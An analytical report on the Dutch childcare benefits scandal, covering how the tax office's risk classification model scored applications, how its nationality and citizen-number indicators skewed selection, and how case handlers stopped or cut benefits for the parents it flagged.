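# Tax officials' deference to algorithmic risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

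## What was the childcare benefits scandal, and what does deferring to a risk score mean?

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefit and demanded that they repay what they had received, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. The officials worked for the Benefits Office (*Toeslagen*), which pays and reclaims income-dependent benefits and was then part of the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration. Families fell into debt, couples divorced, and some parents lost custody of their children. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state is still paying compensation.

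The scandal is also one of the best-known cases of harm involving an algorithm. From April 2013 to November 2019 the Benefits Office used a risk classification model, a statistical model that gave new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefit a risk score, which ranked them by their estimated chance of error. Employees called case handlers checked high-scoring applications by hand and decided whether to pay, lower or stop the benefit. Writers often compare the case with Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a computer compared welfare payments with old tax returns and automatically raised debts against some 470,000 people. The Dutch model raised no debts, and case handlers made the decisions on the applications it scored highly, so an explanation of the harm has to account for what they did.

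### How childcare benefit works

Dutch parents buy childcare from a daycare centre or a registered childminder, and the state refunds part of the bill. The refund depends on the household's income, the number of hours and the hourly price, and poorer households get back a larger share. The Benefits Office pays monthly advances based on the parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours. Once the year is over and the tax administration knows the household's actual income, the office pays the family more or claims money back.

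An honest family can easily end up in debt. In an invented example, a couple buys 100 hours of care a month at €8 an hour, for €800. The state refunds 80 per cent based on their estimated income, which comes to €640 a month, or €7,680 over the year. One of them then works extra shifts, and at the higher income the refund should have been 70 per cent, or €6,720, so they owe €960. Neither did anything wrong, and the same thing happens when a child drops a day of care, a couple separates or a temporary contract becomes permanent. Errors are routine in such a scheme, so finding one is weak evidence of dishonesty.

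The debts in the scandal were far larger than €960, mostly because of the all-or-nothing rule. Under this reading of the law, parents lost the whole year's benefit if their payments or paperwork fell slightly short. If the couple had failed to prove that they paid a few hundred euros of their share of the bill, they would have owed all €7,680, plus the same amount for any other year with a gap.

*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and Law"), the 2024 report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, traces much of the misery to this design. The law made people responsible for the accuracy of the data their benefit was based on. Mistakes were likely, and the possible repayments and fines were high. The inquiry concluded that this combination did the most harm to the people who most needed the government's help. It also found that the distinction between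 deliberate fraud and mistakes had disappeared.

### From tighter checks to two inquiries

The Benefits Office began tightening its checks on childcare benefit around 2010, after frauds by childminding agencies. Political pressure rose sharply in the spring of 2013, when a television programme showed how a gang had collected Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands. The risk classification model went into use that April. In the same year the tax administration set up the CAF anti-fraud team, which ran group investigations of childcare agencies and the parents who used them. Parents who lost their benefit objected and went to court, but for years they were mostly unsuccessful.

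Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, along with two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, brought their story to the wider public in 2018 and 2019. The Benefits Office stopped using the model in November 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee (the 2020 committee) questioned officials and ministers in public, and in December 2020 it published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet, which had already promised compensation, resigned on 15 January 2021.

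After the 2020 committee established what had happened, parliament wanted to know why. It ordered a wider investigation into fraud policy and public services, which reported in February 2024 (the 2024 inquiry). The inquiry found that cabinet and parliament had failed, the agencies had acted unlawfully, and the courts had given people too little protection. It also found that the underlying patterns were still in place and that, without further measures, the same thing could happen again tomorrow.

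### How many victims there were

The government at first expected several thousand victims, and a common estimate around the time of the 2020 committee was 26,000. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation scheme, lists 43,753 recognised victims on 31 December 2025, out of 69,577 parents who had registered. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000. The average award was about €40,400, but roughly six in ten received no more than the minimum, so the total includes both families who lost a modest sum and families who lost their home. Under a policy that the state secretary responsible for the scheme described in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer in March 2026, the standard scheme for further damages does not presume additional harm where a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years.

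The count also depends heavily on how closely the compensation agency examines each case. The agency first ran a quick check on each parent and then a full assessment, with more time, more records and a conversation about the parent's account. About 14,740 of the recognised parents, a third of the total, had failed the quick check and passed the full assessment. Some 2,500 objections were about whether the parent was a victim, and the Ministerie van Financiën had not finished deciding them at the end of 2025, so the number of recognised parents could still rise.

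There is a serious argument that the number of recognised victims should go down. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos. The agency had recognised many parents as victims because, as far as it could tell, the tax administration had stopped their benefit without first writing to give them a chance to justify their claim. Officials warned from the start that a register of sent letters existed and that many of these parents appeared in it. According to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries knew of the register and blocked its use, partly because they feared seeming to mistreat the same families twice. Earlier in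 2026 the government's audit service had confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

State secretary Sandra Palmen rejected the story on 3 July in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The register, she wrote, proves only that a standard letter went out; it does not show whether or how the parent replied. Nor is a missing letter a ground for compensation in its own right. Assessors look for five kinds of treatment:

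- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment;
- demanding too many documents;
- running a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- failing to ask again when information was incomplete;
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

A parent may qualify on several of these grounds at once, and the files do not record which of them rested on a missing letter. Only reassessing every parent could establish the number, and Palmen refuses to order this because the government promised recognised parents it would not reopen their cases.

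Palmen is right that a sent letter does not prove fair treatment. Her objection to the records is weaker, because the Ministerie van Financiën uses the register when parents object, appeal or sue, and records reliable enough for court should be reliable enough for an estimate. NRC's figure comes from insiders and documents rather than a recount of files. If it is correct, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims in the sense the scheme intended. Nobody has a reliable count of the people the state wronged. The figure of 43,753 is best understood as the number of people it has agreed to treat as victims.

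State Secretary Palmen hopes to finish the recovery scheme by the end of 2027, with thousands of objections still open and a budget approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Some parents whom the scheme turned down are still trying to find out what the old files contain about them. In an interim ruling on 25 November 2026, the country's highest general administrative court said the Benefits Office must give more information to refused parents who suspect that it wrongly gave them an intent or gross negligence label (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie*, 2026). Under that label, officials treated a debt as the parent's deliberate or grave fault and could refuse a personal repayment plan.

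All five of Palmen's criteria concern what officials did to a parent once they had the file, not how the file reached them. Even a perfect count of victims would therefore not show how many the model had selected, or whether selection affected how officials treated them.

### What an official can defer to

A flagged case is an application that a model or a rule has selected for checking. A case handler who opens one can accept more or less of what the flag seems to imply. At a minimum, the handler accepts that this application should be checked. No agency can check everything, and most people who check things for a living are assigned their cases. Accepting the selection doesn't commit the handler to any view of the parent.

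The handler may also assume that something is probably wrong with an application because the system picked it. This inference is often mistaken. Suppose that 5 in every 100 applications contain a serious error, and that a model picks out a group in which 20 in every 100 do. The model is useful, because a handler who checks its picks will find four times as many errors as one who checks the same number at random. Yet 80 of every 100 applications it picks contain no serious error. A risk score also has meaning only relative to the other applications in the same run, so some application will rank highest even in a month when nearly all of them are sound.

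Finally, the handler may accept that a penalty is due, so that the parent must lose the benefit, repay past years or be labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. This goes much further than the earlier steps, because the model estimated the chance of an error. A penalty depends on facts and law that such an estimate doesn't cover, including whether the parent paid the childminder, what the legal consequences of a missing receipt are, and whether anyone meant to deceive.

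Deference here means treating a flag or score as a reason to act against someone without independently checking the facts. A handler defers by stopping a benefit because the file carries a flag, but not by merely working through files in the order given. Real cases can be harder to classify. For example, a handler might write to a parent for documents, hear nothing and stop the payments. The handler has learned only that the letter went unanswered, and whether that counts as a check depends on what else the handler tried. Years later, NRC and the finance ministry are disputing much the same point about thousands of files.

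Automation bias is narrower than deference. It means following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, and following it more than one would follow the same advice from a person. Suppose the parent has sent in a contract, invoices and bank statements that all add up. A handler shows automation bias if they remain suspicious because the computer picked the file, but would have let the matter drop had a colleague picked it. If they would have believed the colleague just as stubbornly, the fault is a more general deference, and replacing the model with a person would not fix it. Merely accepting the selection cannot be automation bias, since at that point there is no evidence to override. Officials can also defer without a model. The Benefits Office's older selection rule, High Benefit, High Risk, flagged applicants simply because their benefit was large, and a handler could treat that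 flag as proof of guilt just as easily.

### Two readings of what officials did

The usual account is that officials trusted the risk score. When the model marked parents as risky, case handlers treated the mark as a finding and discounted evidence that should have cleared the parents. If this is right, handlers must have known the score, or at least that a model had selected the file. Parents selected by the model should also have fared worse than parents with similar papers who came to the office's attention another way. It would also follow that better training in how to read a score, or having no score at all, would have spared many of them.

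On the other reading, officials applied the same harsh rules to everyone they checked, however those people were selected. A parent picked at random, because of a tip, or because the benefit was large would have faced the same demand for documents and lost the same year's money over the same missing receipt, even if handlers had ignored the score. The model could still have contributed to the harm, because if it selected some groups more often, those groups would have suffered more, even if no official trusted the score. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry concluded that failings in risk-based checking had caused certain groups to be identified as possible fraudsters more often than others, in breach of their right to equal treatment.

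That inquiry's conclusions mostly favour the second reading, though. They deal with badly designed laws, courts that went along with the agencies, and members of parliament who called for toughness. They also describe budgets that counted on recovered money, which gave agencies a motive to look for extra fraud even where there was none. The risk classification model is one of eight case studies in one chapter on data and fundamental rights. However, a parliamentary inquiry into thirty years of fraud policy was always likely to find causes in policy, and its conclusions about the system cannot show what a case handler was thinking when working on a particular file. According to the foreword, some cases also turned out differently because individuals took risks to help the people concerned, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the rules decided everything.

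## How did the risk classification model choose its cases?

The Benefits Office was selecting applications for extra checks years before it had a statistical model. Its bluntest tool was the High Benefit, High Risk rule, which flagged anyone whose benefits came to more than €20,000 a year. The rule came from the tax side of the organisation, where inspectors applied it to turnover tax. An unusually large claim from a business may well warrant an extra check, but a large claim for childcare benefit mostly means that the parents earn little and use a lot of care.

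If two families each buy 300 hours of care a month for their two children at €8 an hour, each spends €28,800 a year. If the state refunds 80 per cent to the poorer family, that family receives €23,040 and the rule flags it. If the richer family gets back 40 per cent, it receives €11,520 and the rule does not flag it. The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry concluded that the rule in practice selected the people with the lowest incomes. Its claim that low-income parents always landed in the high-risk group was overstated, since a poor parent with one child in care for two days a week would stay well under the threshold.

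### The points table of 2010

Until 2010 the office had put paying on time ahead of checking whether payments were correct. Attitudes changed that summer, and in a memo of 20 July 2010 an official proposed to refine the selection by running a second query over the applications that the High Benefit, High Risk rule had flagged and giving each one points. The Tweede Kamer later reprinted the most striking entries. A foreign applicant would get 10 points, but a Nigerian or Dominican applicant would get 30. Assets and a high monthly income would each take off 50 points. A parent over 40 with a child in daycare would get 20 points, plus 5 for each further year of age.

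Two invented applicants show how this would have worked. Anna is Dutch, lives with her Dutch partner and has some savings. Grace is Nigerian and single, lives in a postcode area the office considers risky, and has an entry in the national credit register. Both are under 40 and claim €21,000. They fall in the same low-income band, so they get equal points for income, which can be left out.

| Indicator | Anna | Grace |
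|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0 | 30 |
| Partner or single | −1 | 5 |
| Assets | −50 | 0 |
| Credit register | 0 | 20 |
| Postcode | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **−51** | **65** |

Even if the two women had identical contracts, invoices and bank statements, Grace would score 116 points more, for reasons unrelated to her childcare. The gap would be 126 if the general 10 points for foreign nationality were added to her 30, but the table doesn't show whether they were.

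The table was a proposed example of a selection model, and the inquiry does not report that the office ever ran it. The 2013 model was a different one, which separated Dutch from non-Dutch applicants without singling out particular countries and had its weights set by a statistical procedure. It did use several of the same characteristics as the table, including income, single parenthood, age and debts.

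The office's enforcement department also built a spreadsheet model for childcare benefit, based on recipients from before 2012. When another check flagged an application, staff could accept it without asking for documents if the parent's score was low, and examine it intensively if the score was high. Using scores this way made it easy for officials to defer to them. The 2013 model officially had a narrower purpose, which was to select the files that officials would review.

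### A launch over a holiday weekend

At the end of 2011 the office got a new computer system that let it check claims before paying, instead of paying first and reclaiming later. It wanted to use the system to catch errors as early as possible. In 2012 it invited the consultancies Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey to present ideas, and chose Deloitte. The firm presented its approach on 12 April 2013, and four days later the office's managers decided to develop it as a pilot.

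The pilot lasted less than two weeks. On 21 April the television programme *Brandpunt* broadcast its report on the Bulgarian benefit fraud. On 25 April the head of the tax administration, the director of the Benefits Office and the leader of its enforcement and intelligence team, Paul Veringmeier, agreed to speed up work on the model. Deloitte's contract followed the next day. Between 27 and 30 April, the weekend of King Willem-Alexander's coronation, staff developed the model further, tested it and put it into use. Gerard Blankestijn, the director, testified that they hurried because of the political and media uproar.

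Veringmeier told the Tweede Kamer's inquiry that nobody had drawn up a functional design or a data protection assessment. The indicators, the characteristics that could raise or lower a score, came from colleagues who had worked at the office for years in supervision, customer service, policy and technical roles. Some were shrewd, such as a rent divisible by ten. Rents usually run to the cent, so a round number suggested that the applicant had guessed instead of copying the figure from the contract. Others, such as nationality, were cruder. In a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën said nationality was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, people without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes.

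The fraud was a poor reason to build the model, because the model could not detect fraud. Sander Koemans, a mathematician who managed Deloitte's team at the office from June 2013, told the committee running the 2024 inquiry under oath in October 2023 that the data gave no way to separate mistakes from fraud, and that everyone involved knew it (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). A parent who had misread the form and a gang member who had lied on it could look the same. The inquiry nevertheless found that the office confused mistakes with fraud once the model was running.

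### Inside a monthly run

Every month, shortly before paying benefits, the office's computer system prepared a draft decision for each recipient. The model read in all the drafts and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1, separately for rent benefit and childcare benefit. It was a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Deloitte had also presented more complicated methods, but the team preferred this one because someone could later work out why an application had scored high. In symbols:

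score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each *x* is the application's value on one indicator, such as 1 for a single parent and 0 for a couple. Each *w* is that indicator's weight, and *b* is a fixed starting value. The computer multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results to *b*, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

The weights came from training cases, which were past applications that staff had labelled right or wrong. Programmers had prepared several dozen indicators. The software tested them in steps, checking whether each addition helped to separate the wrong applications from the right ones, and typically kept ten to fifteen for that month. It also set the cut-offs. For example, if errors were more common above a certain distance between home and daycare, the model used that distance as the cut-off. As far as Koemans remembered, the same cut-off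 applied nationwide, to parents in thinly populated parts of Groningen as well as parents in Rotterdam.

The office wanted to weigh all the indicators together because using them one at a time had gone wrong. Staff had previously checked childcare claims where the child and the applicant were registered at different addresses. Many of these claims came from separated parents who shared custody, where the child was registered at one parent's home and the other parent claimed the benefit.

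Characteristics that add little to a score on their own can raise it sharply in combination. In an example with invented weights, the starting value is −4, single parenthood has a weight of 1, and low income and a large number of childcare hours each have a weight of 1.5. An applicant with none of these characteristics scores 0.02, one who is only a single parent scores 0.05, and one with only a low income scores 0.08. An applicant with all three scores 0.50. In the real model, the people with the highest scores typically matched eight, ten or twelve risk factors at once.

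A committee member asked Koemans how to interpret a score of 0.49. His answer was that one should not, beyond noting that it was lower than the next applicant's and that numbers nearer 1 meant more risk. People often read the output of a logistic regression as a probability, but that works only if the training cases contain right and wrong applications in realistic proportions, and the committee member said that the wrong ones had outnumbered the right ones. What mattered was the order. Suppose that handlers have time for three cases a month and that the highest scores are these:

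| Rank | Scores in March | Scores in April |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.49** | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.12 | **0.49** |

A parent with a risk score of 0.49 could have the highest score in the country in March and be checked, then rank fourth in April and not be checked because the office had time for only three cases. Her income, hours and paperwork would be the same in both months. A highest score of 0.49 in March is plausible because, according to the Ministerie van Financiën, the average score was 0.05 and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

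A high score did not always lead to a check. The office filtered the ranking to keep new applications and changes that would raise the benefit. It also dropped people who had an objection pending or whose application it had recently checked, as the Ministerie van Financiën explained in a second letter, dated 8 December 2021. The technical team then sent a supervision team the remaining list of citizen service numbers, each paired with a benefit.

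Sources differ on how long the list was. Koemans, whose main work there ended in the summer of 2014, remembered 100 to 150 cases per benefit per month, and occasionally 300. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives a similar picture of later years. It describes a check of the 100 highest-scoring applications, and an office policy of checking in principle every application above 0.8 and topping up the list with lower-scoring ones. But the office's own records contain about 26,000 checks on childcare benefit and 66,000 on rent benefit from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 370 and 930 a month. Either the lists grew considerably or the earlier figures cover only some of the checks.

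When the model selected a claim, the office withheld payment until a handler had dealt with the file. People already receiving the benefit kept their old amount while they waited for the increase, but new applicants got nothing in the meantime, sometimes for several months. A parent whose claim was entirely correct could fall behind on daycare bills because the model had ranked the claim as high risk.

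### What "self-learning" meant

The office had asked Deloitte for a self-learning model, and members of the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening spent a good part of Koemans's hearing asking what the model had learned by itself. Koemans said that statistics, not an official's hunch, determined which indicators counted and where the cut-offs lay. He also said that after a handler judged a selected application right or wrong, the verdict could go back into the training data, which the team used to estimate a new version of the model each month. One member objected that this was simply feeding a model new cases. Koemans called the disagreement semantic and said that he did not regard logistic regression as artificial intelligence.

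People were involved at every stage. Staff thought up the indicators, labelled the examples and approved each new version of the model. The monthly updates lapsed for a time when the office ran the model without Deloitte, which raised this and other problems in 2016.

In the approval step, experienced staff looked at the selected applications on the day of each run and reported that they too considered 90 to 95 per cent of them high-risk. The managers were pleased. But staff made this judgement before anyone had contacted the parents or seen a document, so the figure cannot have measured how many applications were wrong. It measured how far staff agreed with a model built from the office's own ideas about risk and its own earlier verdicts. They may have been deferring to the computer or recognising their own assumptions in its output, and the percentage cannot be used to tell which.

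### The feedback loop

A model that sends cases to officials and is then trained on their verdicts can end up confirming its own selections. The documents establish several parts of such a loop, but the rest is inference. The team built the model using checked and corrected cases from the forerunner of the tax administration's fraud register as examples. Later it added verdicts on the model's own selections. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, it also added verdicts on people on a watch list, whose every application or change went to a handler for a long period.

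Suppose that 5 per cent of applications contain an error, among both recent immigrants and everyone else. Staff build the training data from 100 wrong applications in a fraud register and 100 correct ones from ordinary checks. Because tip-offs and publicity have concentrated on immigrants, their applications make up 60 of the wrong examples but only 20 of the correct ones. In the training data, 75 per cent of immigrants' applications are therefore wrong (60 of 80), compared with 33 per cent of everyone else's (40 of 120). The model will rank immigrants as higher risk, although both groups make errors at the same rate.

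Handlers check mostly immigrants the next month. They find errors, as they would in any group, and the all-or-nothing rule adds to the number. Those verdicts become new training examples of incorrect claims. Similar gaps in other parents' paperwork never enter the data, because nobody asks for the documents.

Checking one group more often does not by itself distort a regression. If handlers had drawn 2,000 immigrants and 200 other people at random and found errors in 5 per cent of each group, the model would have learned no difference between them. Distortion arises when staff take examples of incorrect applications from one source and correct ones from another, or judge one group's paperwork more severely. Handlers' verdicts can also correct a model instead of confirming its earlier scores. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the weight on nationality shrank over the years because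 handlers kept finding that applications from people without Dutch nationality were in order.

The inquiry concluded that nobody had tested whether the indicators were valid, while Koemans and the ministry said the software had tested them all. These claims may be compatible, because the software tested only whether an indicator separated the right examples from the wrong ones in the training data. Only a random sample could have shown whether those examples resembled benefit recipients in general.

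Accounts differ on whether the office ever drew a proper random sample. A committee member told Koemans that an earlier witness had denied it. Koemans replied that his team had supplied lists for random samples and had received some of the cases back with verdicts, but he knew of no report on them. The ministry also wrote that staff had assessed randomly chosen applications over the years. Staff probably did assess some random cases, but the number is unknown.

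The Tweede Kamer's investigators could not reconstruct how the model had worked because the files they received lacked its inputs, the model itself and, most importantly, the results of its runs. They had only scorecard programs, some general software and two training databases, from 2014 and 2019. They still listed among the model's failings that it repeatedly selected the same groups and so strengthened a feedback loop of confirmation bias. The design certainly allowed this, but without the results of the runs nobody can say how strong the effect was.

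The model alone does not seem to have often selected the same people more than once. It led to about 92,000 checks on 79,000 people, so at least 66,000 of them had only one such check. Some may have faced further checks through the watch list or the High Benefit, High Risk rule, which these totals exclude.

### Who ended up on the list

Those totals come from the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the finance ministry sent to parliament in April 2022. The analysis identified the applications that handlers had checked after the model selected them, and compared those applicants with everyone receiving the same benefit. The comparison covers 2015 to 2019 because records for 2013 were missing and those for 2014 were incomplete.

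| | Childcare benefit: checked | Childcare benefit: all recipients | Rent benefit: checked | Rent benefit: all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average yearly income* | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% | n/a | n/a |
| Median age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

*The applicant's income for childcare benefit, the household's for rent benefit.

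Parents who were checked had the same number of children as other recipients, 1.8 on average, but claimed far more care. Their claims implied 147 working hours a month for the parent who worked least, compared with 57 in the whole population. Most of them would probably still have been checked if one characteristic had been different, because the others would have kept their risk scores near the top.

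There were also too few childcare checks for the model to explain the whole scandal. Even if each of the 26,000 checks had involved a different parent and ended in injustice, they would not account for all 43,753 people whom the state has recognised as victims. The missing months of 2013 would not close the gap if the lists were as short as Koemans remembered, which means that many parents must have got into trouble some other way.

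The ministry offered a partly innocent explanation for the skewed selection, which was that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so run the greatest risk of large repayments. This explains the High Benefit, High Risk rule well, but it is less convincing for a model that estimated the chance of an error, since a claim's size alone does not make it more likely to be wrong. Poor single parents who used a lot of care may have made more mistakes, or they may have had more trouble producing the documents that handlers demanded. The analysis compares who was checked, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

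### Nationality and the citizen number

Primary documents show that the model used both Dutch nationality and the age of the citizen service number as indicators for both childcare and rent benefit. The inquiry's table of notable indicators is misleading because it lists nationality only under rent benefit and the age of the number only under childcare benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight childcare benefit scorecards dated between March 2016 and April 2019. The May 2018 scorecard lists two possible values for nationality, worth 8 points and −1 point, and the office's director confirmed that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk. The office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

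Sources also disagree about whether the model used place of residence. The inquiry names postcode area as one of the model's indicators, and the 2010 proposal included it, but according to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* the model had no indicator for place of residence. City dwellers were still overrepresented among the highest scores, presumably because they more often had other characteristics that raised the score.

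The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful. Foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can claim childcare benefit, so checking residence status might have had a purpose, but the model did not check it. It treated a Swede who was entitled to the benefit as riskier than a Dutch neighbour with the same claim. The authority found that less intrusive means were available and that the distinction was discriminatory because it had no objective justification.

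In its decision on the fine, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens dated this violation from March 2016 to October 2018. The starting date reflects the evidence it had collected; the tax administration had said that the indicator had been in use since 2013. The investigation did not cover rent benefit. In 2021, the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The fine also covered two practices outside the model: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and using applicants' nationality to search for organised fraud.

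The age of the citizen number attracted less attention. People born in the Netherlands generally get their number as infants and immigrants get theirs on arrival, so an adult with a two-year-old number has almost certainly come from abroad. The office knew this, and its documentation described the indicator's purpose as determining how long someone had been in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged the link with nationality only in April 2022, after the fine, and then informed the data protection authority.

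This proxy may have reached people the nationality indicator missed. Half of the parents checked had a number no more than about two years old, but only 21 per cent lacked Dutch nationality. Unless the data are faulty, many of the parents with recent numbers must have been Dutch citizens who had recently arrived, for example from the Caribbean parts of the kingdom.

Even without nationality as an indicator, the childcare model gave its highest scores disproportionately to single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. In November 2019 officials examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, after the indicator was removed. About 87 per cent of these applicants were single, against 14 per cent of the rest, and 82 per cent had a household income below €20,000, against 7 per cent. People without Dutch nationality made up 21 per cent of the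 top 1,000 and less than 5 per cent of everyone else.

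## How did officials treat the cases the model picked?

After each monthly run, the list of selected applications went to case handlers in the office's supervision teams. A handler compared each application with the conditions in the law and decided what the household would get.

Suppose a parent, Marta, starts a new job and applies for childcare benefit of €900 a month towards a daycare bill of €1,000. The office's computer drafts a decision in her favour, but the model ranks the draft among the riskiest of the month. The office holds back the payment, while Marta still owes the daycare centre the full bill. A handler writes to ask for the contract, the invoices and proof that she paid her share. If the documents support her claim, the office pays what she applied for. If they show fewer hours than she claimed, the handler lowers the benefit. If she sends the contract but forgets the bank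 statements, the law requires a reminder with a new deadline, and the handler may stop the benefit only after that deadline has also passed.

In several of its work processes the office did not wait that long. It used a stop-and-remind letter (*stop-rappelbrief*), which asked again for the missing papers and stopped the benefit at the same time, so Marta would have lost the money before she could reply. In its study of how handlers treated the model's cases, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the Benefits Office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, acknowledged that the law did not allow this. It no longer uses the letter.

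A handler could also mark Marta's file *afwijkend behandelen* ("treat differently"), which sent every later change or new application to manual review. If she applied again in June with all her papers in order, the computer would not pay her until a handler had reviewed the application. One purpose of the mark was to stop people from reapplying to undo the result of a check. The work instructions did not make clear when to use the mark, so handlers used their own judgement.

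A parent who already received the benefit and asked for an increase had more to lose. The old amount continued during the check, but the handler was free to stop the whole benefit instead of just refusing the increase. Until the end of 2019 the office applied the all-or-nothing rule, so a small gap could be enough to lose everything. The Ministerie van Financiën has also admitted that staff lost documents parents had sent, or recorded them badly, and then cut the benefit because they were missing.

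### What the handler knew

The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in a November 2021 letter that handlers knew neither why an application had been selected nor its risk score. Amnesty International's report on the model, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), also said that civil servants got no explanation for a high score, and treated this as one of the system's main faults. If handlers never saw the scores, the usual account of the scandal in its simplest form, that they trusted the scores too much, is wrong.

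But five months after making that statement, the Ministerie van Financiën reported that the office had used the scores more widely than it had told parliament. Staff had added them to the assessments of a screening team, which judged signs of abuse and helped decide when to open a CAF investigation. That team could pass its information to CAF investigators, fraud teams and the handlers who did intensive manual review. The model's monthly selections went to teams from the same intensive-review branch, so some handlers may have seen scores for some parents. There is no count of how often this happened. In 2023 the consultancy PwC concluded that one part of the wider use, the office's joint projects with other agencies, had not led directly to benefits being cut or stopped.

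Handlers could know that the model had flagged a file without seeing its risk score. Dienst Toeslagen's 2024 study compared the written instructions for handling the model's cases with those for cases from the High Benefit, High Risk rule. Separate instructions are of little use unless handlers know which kind of case they have. The study also describes the model's selections as applications marked "high risk". Handlers who knew that these files came from the riskiest end of the ranking could become suspicious without knowing the exact scores.

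The model gave handlers no reason for picking a file, which probably made their checks worse. If a colleague had passed on Marta's file because the daycare centre was 60 kilometres from her home, the handler could have called the centre, learned that it was next to her new workplace, and closed the case. Without a reason, a handler could clear a file only by checking everything, which meant asking the parent to prove everything. The handler also could not tell the parent which part of the application had looked wrong.

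The office designed its next selection method to avoid this problem. The treatment choice model, which it decided to try out on 500 rent benefit applications in September 2021, picks an application because of a specific oddity, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. The handler knows the reason and tells the applicant.

### What happened to 93,000 applications

Dienst Toeslagen's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (January 2024) counts handlers' decisions in every case the model sent them from 2014 to 2019. Data for 2013, the year with the most political pressure, is again missing.

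| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Benefit stopped | 39% | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 24% | 29% |
| Benefit unchanged | 30% | 26% |
| Benefit raised | 7% | 6% |
| Average yearly benefit before the check | €9,971 | €2,099 |
| Average change | −€4,488 | −€896 |
| Median change | −€1,526 | −€205 |

The count of 26,000 childcare applications matches the early estimate of 26,000 victims only by coincidence. The applications include thousands that handlers left unchanged.

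Handlers lowered or stopped the benefit in 63 per cent of the childcare cases and 68 per cent of the rent cases. They left 7,866 childcare applications unchanged but reduced 9,046, more than a third, by over €5,000. The largest single reduction was €75,224. Rent benefit is much smaller, and well over a third of the reductions there were €500 or less. Childcare checks were also more likely than rent checks to affect another year's benefit, and in 5,742 childcare cases the benefit for the year before or after changed as well.

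Handlers stopped childcare benefit and rent benefit equally often, in 39 per cent of cases. The all-or-nothing rule concerned childcare benefit, so it cannot explain why they stopped rent benefit just as often. The figures on letters suggest a shared cause. Handlers wrote to 18,306 childcare applicants for documents, and 7,946 (43 per cent) sent none. For rent benefit the share was 42 per cent. Of the 10,181 childcare benefits that handlers stopped, they stopped 6,699 (about two in three) after a letter and no reminder. For rent benefit it was 18,129 out of 26,069 (seven in ten).

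The difficult case at the start of this report, in which an official requests documents, gets no reply and stops the payments, therefore seems to have been typical. An applicant may not reply because she knows she has no right to the money. But she may also have moved, be unable to understand the letter, be waiting for an invoice from the daycare centre, or have sent documents that the office lost. Another 1,343 parents ended their childcare benefit themselves during the check. Some had presumably claimed too much, and others may have decided that the money was not worth the trouble.

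The final settlements give a rough indication of whether the stops were justified. In 18,832 of the childcare cases, the parent eventually received a final award above zero for the year in question. The other 7,222 did not end in an award, so even if all of them were stopped cases, the parent was entitled to something in at least 2,959 of the 10,181 stopped cases. Not all of these stops were mistakes, since a parent whose benefit ends in June can still be entitled to it for January to May. But the final award was on average about €1,000 higher than the amount the handler had left, which suggests that some parents got back part of what they had lost. On average, 530 days passed between the check and the final award.

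Few people challenged the decisions. Dienst Toeslagen's January 2024 data show 3,736 objections and 334 court appeals for the two benefits together. At most one in ten parents whose childcare benefit went down objected. This is weak evidence that the rest agreed with the outcome, because an objection took about four months and an appeal almost ten months more, and parents still had to pay their daycare bills in the meantime.

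### How many victims the model had selected

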